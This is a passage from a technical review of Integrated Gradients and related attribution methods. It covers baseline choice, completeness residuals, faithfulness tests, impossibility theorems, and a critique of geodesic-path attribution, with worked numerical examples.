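When two inputs to a curved model are compared using the same baseline, the baseline cancels out of the difference in total attribution but not out of the differences in individual feature scores. In x₁·x₂, going from (1,3) to (2,3) raises the output by 3. With the baseline (0,0), the scores of both features rise by 1.5, although x₂ has not changed. With the baseline (0,3), the score of x₁ rises by 3 and that of x₂ stays at 0. Anyone auditing a neural network for fairness should therefore try several shared baselines before concluding that a gap in feature scores comes from the model.

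When the baseline distribution depends on the input, the average baseline output changes with the input too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes baselines made by adding Gaussian noise to the image being explained. The scores then describe how the image's output differs from the average output of its noisy copies. For a linear model, this difference is zero, and so is every score. In the running example, if the noise in the two features is independent, the output and the average output of the noisy copies are both 6, and the scores are (0,0). The article cuts the noise off at the valid pixel range, so the baselines approach a fixed distribution of random images as the noise gets very strong.

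Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, build each baseline by copying some randomly chosen features from the input and leaving the others at a default value. For F = x₁ + x₂ at (2,3) with a default of zero, the baselines have an average output of 1.25, so the scores sum to 3.75 instead of the full output of 5. They accept this because they want relative contributions, but it makes scores from two inputs hard to compare.

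### Is a smoothed reference more robust?

Path-sampled IG draws its baselines from the line between x' and the input, so its zero point also varies. Kamalov and colleagues call this zero point a "smoothed baseline" prediction and say it makes completeness robust to local fluctuations of the model at x'.

A small change to the running example tests this. Start from (0,0), sample the path uniformly, and add one of two straight-sided bumps to the output along the path:

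| Change to the model | IG total | Path-sampled IG total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 |
| Spike of height 1 at x', falling to 0 within 1% of the path | 5 | 3.995 |
| Bump of height 1 over the middle 20% of the path | 6 | 3.9 |

The claim is right about x' itself, because the spike hardly affects the path-sampled total. The drawback is that this total depends on the model along the whole segment, whereas IG's total depends only on the two end points.

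However, IG's split between features does depend on the segment. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* calls the resulting distortions "shadows". In one test, it computed attributions for a fixed point while moving a bump in the output around a circle. IG's attributions changed substantially when the bump crossed the straight path, even though the bump was always far from the fixed point. The effect was weaker but still present for Reveal-IG, which averages over broad distributions early on its path.

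If the only concern is a fluctuation near x', sampling the whole path is unnecessary. Drawing baselines uniformly from the first 5% of the path would reduce the effect of the spike from 1 to 0.1, and the middle of the path would not affect the total.

### Two forecast runs

Banks face this choice in practice when they explain changes in their forecasts. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, consider the systems US banks use to predict credit losses for stress tests and accounting. The loan portfolio, the economic scenario and the models may all change between two runs, and risk managers want to know how much each change contributed to the difference in the forecasts.

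IG with the first run as the baseline and the second as the input divides up the difference between the two runs' forecasts. Expected Gradients, which Mei and Lin call Gradient SHAP, divides up the difference between the second run's forecast and the average forecast over a set of reference runs. Suppose predicted losses rise from $5.0 billion in the first run to $5.6 billion in the second, and plausible reference runs average $5.2 billion. IG then divides up $0.6 billion, and Expected Gradients divides up $0.4 billion. A manager who has to account for the change since last year needs the $0.6 billion figure.

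Mei and Lin see a use for a set of baselines when the bank is uncertain about the first run or has several plausible reference runs. They say the set needs a clear economic interpretation and that the bank should keep a record of it. They give no numerical results. They also warn that gradient methods often don't suit these systems, because two runs may contain different loans and many models sort balances into buckets, which makes their outputs change in jumps.

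### The case for sampling the data evenly

Researchers disagree about which baseline distribution is best, partly because they want to answer different questions. The choice of baseline can change the results considerably even for ordinary IG. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), IG scored 0.156 on a faithfulness measure with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with a mean-colour image and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) raises the possibility that no single baseline suits all inputs.

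Erion and colleagues sample baselines uniformly from the training data, so the user doesn't have to choose one. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* supports this approach on the grounds that supervised learning already assumes that training and test data share a distribution, so the same distribution can stand in for an unknown feature. But the article also raises the question of whether choosing a distribution only postpones the problem, and it doesn't identify a best baseline.

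The evidence for even sampling is modest. Erion and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00007 for their 17 wins on 18 synthetic benchmarks. This assumes the benchmarks are independent, but all 18 are variations on keeping or removing the top-ranked features, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* found Expected Gradients ahead of IG on two measures and behind on two, mostly by less than the margins of error.

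### Weighting by fitness

Tran and colleagues object to weighting all baselines equally, because those that produce poor explanations dilute the better ones. They give more weight to baselines whose top-ranked pixels, when masked, quickly halve the model's score. On six image classifiers, the resulting maps did 24% to 35% better than Expected Gradients on a deletion test, which masks pixels in order of attribution and tracks how fast the score falls.

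This result is partly circular, because the weights reward almost the same thing that the test measures. A second test avoids that problem by measuring how well the maps overlap with the labelled object. On that test, the reported averages improved by 7% to 17%. However, the experiments used only five to ten baselines per image, so some of the advantage may come from reducing the noise of a very small sample.

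The weighted reference value is also hard to explain. It is the average output over baselines that happen to yield effective masks for this image, and few users would think to ask about that average.

### Weighting towards neutral predictions

Hentschel instead starts by asking why the model predicts this value rather than the neutral prediction it would make without any information about the case. For regression, the neutral prediction is the average outcome, f₀. Many inputs can have this prediction, so Hentschel averages IG over them. In practice, he gives each training example less weight the further its prediction is from f₀, then makes a small correction so that the weighted average prediction is exactly f₀.

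In the simulation, the model was (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, the features were independent standard normal variables, and f₀ was 2. At the input (3,1), where the output is 5, the methods compare as follows:

| Baselines | Reference value | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average input, (0,0) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| All inputs (Expected Gradients) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Inputs with neutral predictions | 2 | 2.44 | 0.56 | 3 |

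The last two rows have the same total but a different split. Hentschel calls the difference a bias in Expected Gradients, which is correct only if one already accepts the neutral inputs as the target. Inputs with neutral predictions have an average x₂ of 0.44, so using them as the baseline oddly gives a case with the overall average x₂ of 0 a score of −0.44 for that feature. The set of neutral inputs also changes whenever the model does, which makes models harder to compare.

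The practical advantage is speed. Expected Gradients needed 3.8 times as many baselines for the same precision in the simulation, but only 1.08 times as many for a typical image in a test on handwritten digits. On the Ames houses, explaining 1,000 predictions took 1.5 seconds instead of 18.7. The two methods ranked the features almost identically over the whole dataset, with a correlation of 0.996, but for 17% to 20% of individual houses, the most important feature under the neutral method differed from that under the alternative baselines.

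Papers also differ on what makes a baseline neutral. *FRInGe* searches for a baseline to which the model gives every class the same probability. For a disease that affects 1% of people, that reference is 0.5, whereas Hentschel's would correspond to 0.01. A patient with a predicted probability of 0.3 is well below the first reference and far above the second.

### Healthy versions of the same patient

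Training data can make poor baselines when a disease shows up as something missing. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pressure recordings from the gullet, where the abnormality can be the absence of the usual pressure waves. An all-zero baseline matches the diseased region and hides it. Random training images are realistic, but their anatomy is unrelated to the patient's, so the path from a training image to the patient's image passes through implausible images.

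Their solution is to generate a healthy version of the patient's own scan and use that as the baseline. The zero point then differs for every patient, which suits the question: why does the model see disease in this scan and not in a healthy version of it? They tested the idea by measuring the share of attribution that fell outside the region marked as diseased:

| Baselines | Gullet pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
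|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero image | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 50 random training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 50 generated healthy versions (diffusion model) | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

On brain scans, Expected Gradients with random training images as baselines did clearly worse than a single black image. Restricting the baselines to real scans of healthy patients barely helped (0.74), so the benefit comes from matching the baseline to the individual patient, not just from using a healthy group.

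However, the measure favours generated baselines, because they differ from the input mainly in the diseased region and IG gives little attribution to a pixel that barely changes. If a classifier relied on a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, and the healthy version kept that label, the label would get no attribution. The model's gradients do contribute something, since subtracting the healthy version from the scan alone put 87% to 97% of the total outside the marked region.

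Geiger and colleagues also found a sign that their classifiers may use information from elsewhere in the image. They removed everything outside the marked region from an attribution map, then deleted pixels from the image in the order the map ranked them. If the classifier relied only on that region, its confidence should have dropped quickly, but it did not on any of the three datasets. Deleting pixels also creates unnatural images, which could explain the result, and they could not determine which explanation was correct. Until someone does, a hospital checking a classifier for shortcuts should also run Expected Gradients with ordinary training data as baselines, because those baselines vary in the parts of the scan that a healthy version leaves unchanged.

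## What a small residual does and does not show

A small residual is direct evidence only that the numerical integration was accurate. It is not direct evidence that the scores divide the output change in a defensible way or that they identify the features the model relies on.

| Claim | What the residual adds | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The integration is accurate | A large residual counts against it if the code is correct and the output has no jumps; a small one supports it without proving it | Scores that stay the same when the number of steps doubles |
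| The split is defensible | Nothing | The axioms behind the method and the question the user is asking |
| The model relies on the high-scoring features | Very little | Changing those features and running the model again |

For continuously differentiable models, the residual is the quadrature error in the sum of the attributions, as Feng and colleagues also prove. It can therefore be small even when the attributions of individual features are wrong, because their errors can cancel in the sum.

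A small residual does not show that the total is split correctly between the features, since (3,3), (0,6) and (6,0) all sum to 6 in the running example. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

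Achara and colleagues concluded that their original synthetic questions could be used to check the arithmetic but not to show that the scores reliably recover meaningful evidence, so they revised the dataset.

### Completeness as one faithfulness test

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaves on a given input. Yeh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, measure this by changing the input and comparing the change in output with the change that the scores predict. One version resets a set S of features to their baseline values. The prediction error is then

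Σ_{i∈S} Aᵢ − [F(x) − F(x with S at baseline)]

Infidelity is the average of the squared error over random choices of S. If S always contains every feature, infidelity is the squared completeness residual. Smaller sets ask for more, as the running example shows:

| Features reset to 0 | Drop in output | Sum of their IG scores | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| x₂ | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| Both | 6 | 6 | 0 |

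If the three sets are equally likely, IG has an infidelity of 6. Scores of (4,4) lower it to 4, the minimum, but they sum to 8 and leave a residual of −2. The scores that do best on the broader test are therefore not complete.

Other faithfulness tests can disagree with one another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare infidelity with two tests of a selected set of features. Sufficiency measures how much of the model's score remains when only those features are kept, and comprehensiveness measures how much the score drops when they are deleted. They show that any two of the three tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

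For example, the model 0.5 × max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4x₃ gives a score of 0.9 when every feature is 1. Removing a feature sets it to 0. Keeping only x₁ gives 0.5 and keeping only x₃ gives 0.4, so x₁ ranks higher on sufficiency. Deleting x₁ doesn't change the score because x₂ is still 1, while deleting x₃ lowers it by 0.4, so x₃ ranks higher on comprehensiveness.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete specification and that the setting has to justify the rest of the specification. Their case study is the notice in which US lenders must list their principal reasons for turning down a loan application. They find that this setting justifies some choices in one bank's proposed procedure for selecting reasons but leaves others open.

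### Useful rankings with large residuals

Nguyen tested whether attributions with large residuals can still rank tokens usefully. The test used OLMoE-1B-7B, the mixture-of-experts model whose residual stayed large and erratic as the number of steps grew. For 120 questions, Nguyen attributed each generated token to the prompt and the tokens generated before it.

Nguyen removed 12 tokens per target in order of attribution (deletion) or revealed them in that order (insertion), then compared the area under each score curve with the areas for five random orders. The attribution order beat the random orders on 91% of targets under deletion and 78% under insertion. An order no better than chance would do so on about half.

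The rank correlation between the residual and the advantage over random was −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion, so larger residuals went with slightly worse rankings. With 120 questions, the standard error is about 0.09, so the correlation is probably real, but it is too weak for the residual to predict which rankings are good.

This is not very surprising, because the tests use only the order of the scores. Doubling every score in a complete attribution leaves the order unchanged but creates a residual as large as the output change.

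The faithfulness test compares IG only with random order, which is easy to beat, and not with any other method, so it isn't enough to support Nguyen's claim that the rankings are correct. Some of IG's advantage over random order may also come from tokens that carry no content. The chat template received 36% of the absolute attribution, much of it on the start-of-text token. Language models often attend heavily to that token, so deleting it early could damage the output whatever the question was.

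The correlations also provide little evidence about whether reducing a residual from 50% to 1% would improve a ranking, because typical residuals on this model were around half the output change or more. Like the routing test, the experiment covers only IG and short answers.

Deletion and insertion tests also have weaknesses. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that how they rank attribution methods depends heavily on what replaces the removed features. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that dense heatmaps put a method at a disadvantage because a little noise can change how words are ranked. The paper offers this to explain a poor result for its own method, but the concern is reasonable when many scores are nearly equal.

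### What complete and linear methods cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some simple questions about a model's behaviour, even exact attributions from complete and linear methods, such as IG and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of models are the sums of its scores for each model.

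Three one-feature models show why. The baseline is 0 and the input is 2.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score of x | Output if x rises slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Rises |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Stays the same |
| min(x, 3 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Falls |

Completeness forces the score to be 1 in every row, so a reader cannot tell from the score whether the function rises or falls next. Suppose the reader guesses "rises" with probability p and "falls" otherwise. The guess is right for x/2 with probability p and for min(x, 3 − x) with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1 for every p, so averaged over the two functions, the guess is right half the time, the same as a coin toss.

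With more features and random baselines, attribution scores can still miss a change in the model's slope at the input. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions fᵢ, Expected Gradients gives feature i the score fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ(Bᵢ)]. This score depends only on the value of fᵢ at the input and its average value over the baselines, and both can stay the same while the slope changes.

The theorem applies to recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a better decision. A high score for income doesn't guarantee that earning more would help. The theorem also applies to checking whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as a hospital's label on an X-ray. In the second row, small changes to x have no effect, yet x has the same score as in the other rows.

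The main assumption is that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet. In the example, the class has to contain models that agree at the baseline and the input but differ just beyond the input. If the reader knows that the model is linear, a score of 1 over a distance of 2 implies a slope of ½, and the ambiguity disappears. The result also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that scores are uninformative for a typical trained network. It is consistent with rankings that beat random ones on 91% of targets.

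IG satisfies both completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what a reader can infer from the scores. Sarpong and Commey instead describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely, after which running the model repeatedly can work better than using a complex attribution method. At x = 2.1 the three models return 1.05, 1 and 0.9, which answers the question. The gradient at the input also gives the right answer here, although it fails to explain how a saturated output arose.

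### Replies to the theorem

In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) object that tests of local slope are "ill-posed" for SHAP because a SHAP value measures a height. They prove that SHAP can pass every such test within a class of models if and only if the class has no interactions between features.

This is consistent with the table, where no model has any interactions, because Enouen and Liu's proof uses the SHAP values at every input that differs from the original in one feature, while the theorem is about a reader who has only the scores at the original input. A plot of the score against x would distinguish the three models, but so would a plot of the output, which takes less computation.

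Their result leads to a practical check, which is to train a generalised additive model, a sum of one-feature functions, on the same data. If it matches the original model's accuracy, they consider SHAP values generally trustworthy for that dataset. On a bird-classification task, the additive model was far less accurate than the original. Their theorem is about the version of SHAP that draws absent features conditionally on the known ones, so it does not carry over directly to IG.

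Nguyen correctly notes that IG leaves a large residual with expert routing, so it isn't complete and doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. But this doesn't make the scores more informative. Adding 5·[x > 1] to each model in the table raises the outputs at x = 2 to 6 and leaves the IG scores at 1, so every residual is 5. The scores still cannot show whether the output is about to rise or fall.

### A rule against cancellation

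Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, try to strengthen completeness. They worry that a method can give one feature a large positive score and another a large negative one while still getting the total right. Their extra axiom, no-cancellation completeness, requires

Σᵢ |Aᵢ(x)| = |F(x) − F(x')|

For a path method, the scores already sum to the output change, so the axiom holds exactly when no two scores have opposite signs.

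They propose to meet it by replacing the straight path with a geodesic, a shortest path under a measure of distance based on the model's gradient. The length of a path γ is

L(γ) = ∫₀¹ |Σᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(α)) × γᵢ'(α)| dα

This is the total distance the output travels up and down along the path. Their theorem is that a path satisfies no-cancellation completeness if and only if it is the geodesic. The theorem assumes that F is continuously differentiable, that its gradient is nonzero except perhaps at isolated points of the path, that a geodesic exists, and that each feature's integrand is continuous.

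The function f = 2x₁ − x₂, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), meets all these conditions and is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. Its gradient is (2,−1) everywhere, so every path gives scores of (2,−1). They sum to 1, the correct output change, but their absolute values sum to 3. The straight path is a geodesic because the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 along it, and no path between these end points can be shorter than 1.

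The error in the proof is the claim that a geodesic always moves parallel to the gradient. A path from (0,0) that stays parallel to the gradient (2,−1) never reaches (1,1). Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that their measure of distance is degenerate and suggest adding a small amount of ordinary distance to it. With that change, the geodesic for a linear function is the straight line, which still gives attributions of (2,−1).

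The converse fails too. For f = x₁ + x₂ with the same endpoints, let both features follow 5α − 4α², which rises above 1 and then returns to it. The scores are (1,1), so the axiom holds, but the path has L1 length 4.25 and the shortest has length 2. The proof is wrong here because the sign of an integral doesn't rule out sign changes in the integrand.

If a path always moves along the gradient, or always against it, the features' contributions all have the same sign, so none cancel. For example, the straight path from (0,0) to (2,−1) follows the gradient of 2x₁ − x₂ and gives scores of (4,1), which sum to the output change of 5.

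Choosing a different path cannot make no-cancellation completeness hold in general. Any method that satisfies completeness and linearity and gives ignored features zero attribution must assign the scores (2,−1) to this function, because 2x₁ contributes 2 through x₁ and −x₂ contributes −1 through x₂. These scores violate no-cancellation completeness.

The axiom is also not desirable in general, because negative scores often describe the model correctly. Suppose x₁ measures a signal plus background noise, x₂ measures the noise alone, and the model computes x₁ − x₂. At (5,2), with a zero baseline, the scores are 5 and −2. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it has no association with the signal but helps to predict it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises IG and Shapley methods for giving such variables nonzero scores. The criticism is fair if the user wants to find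 variables related to the signal, but the model does use x₂, and a score of 0 would hide that. The residual is 0 whether the user wants to find variables related to the signal or variables the model uses.

### How the geodesic method performed

A different path could still give better explanations even though the theorem is flawed. Salek and Enguehard first tested the idea on a network that separates points in two interlocking half-moons. IG gave very different scores to points with nearly the same output, and large scores of opposite sign cancelled. For this problem, they approximated the geodesic with a shortest path through a graph of neighbouring points.

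One test ranked the points by total absolute attribution and measured how many in the top half the network had assigned to the target class. Summed over noise levels, the scores were 0.531 for the geodesic method, 0.520 for occlusion (which removes features and observes the output), 0.487 for IG and 0.299 for a random ranking. The maximum was 0.60. The test favours the geodesic method by design, since no-cancellation completeness would make total absolute attribution track the output.

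The second test used 100 photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset and a ConvNext classifier. A graph is impractical for images, so the method adjusts a straight path to avoid steep regions. (The printed formula has the opposite sign and would attract the path to them, presumably by mistake.)

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Log-odds measure | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geodesic method | 0.27 | 1.44 | About 14 minutes |
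| IG | 0.21 | 1.25 | About 1 second |
| Gradient times input | 0.21 | 1.28 | Under 1 second |
| Random | 0.16 | 0.86 | – |

Both measures follow how the prediction changes as the top-ranked pixels are masked, and higher is better on each. The gains are large enough to justify a follow-up, but there are no confidence intervals and only one real dataset. The gains also can't be attributed to the absence of cancellation, because the image version only approximates a geodesic and its end points can drift slightly from the true baseline and input.

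### The case for keeping the check

Computing the residual with a fixed baseline requires only two model outputs and no extra gradients. The residual can reveal mistakes that are not visible in a heatmap.

For example, Salek and Enguehard's formula for the graph version adds up the average slopes on all the segments of the path, then multiplies the sum by the feature's whole movement from baseline to input. The correct formula multiplies each segment's average slope by the feature's movement within that segment, then adds up the products. For 2x₁ − x₂ and a path of three segments, the printed formula gives (6,−3) instead of (2,−1), and the residual of −2 reveals the error. Their plotted scores add up correctly, so their code presumably differs from the printed formula.

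The check also confirms that the scores are in units of the output. If they sum to a known change of 6 logits, a score of 3 is half of that change under the chosen method.

Liu and colleagues check the contributions of individual chains of neurons as well as the residual, which measures only the error in their total. At 64 steps, the typical error in a chain's contribution, measured against its value at 512 steps, was at least 100 times smaller than the contribution itself.

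### The case against ranking methods by it

Ranking methods by their residuals mostly compares their numerical procedures. The causal method's residual on gene-expression data was much larger than IG's, but *Causal Integrated Gradients* calls the gap "as expected rather than indicative of worse attribution quality", because the method has more to approximate. Neither the larger residual nor this explanation establishes whether the causal method's scores are as good as IG's.

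Ranking by residual would also put methods whose totals are exact by construction ahead of IG, even one that splits the output change equally among the features. The residual works better as an entry requirement. Evaluators can fix a tolerance, add steps until each method meets it, and then compare the methods on their intended task. If a method can't meet the tolerance because the model's output jumps, its scores may still be worth testing, but they shouldn't be presented as shares of the output change.
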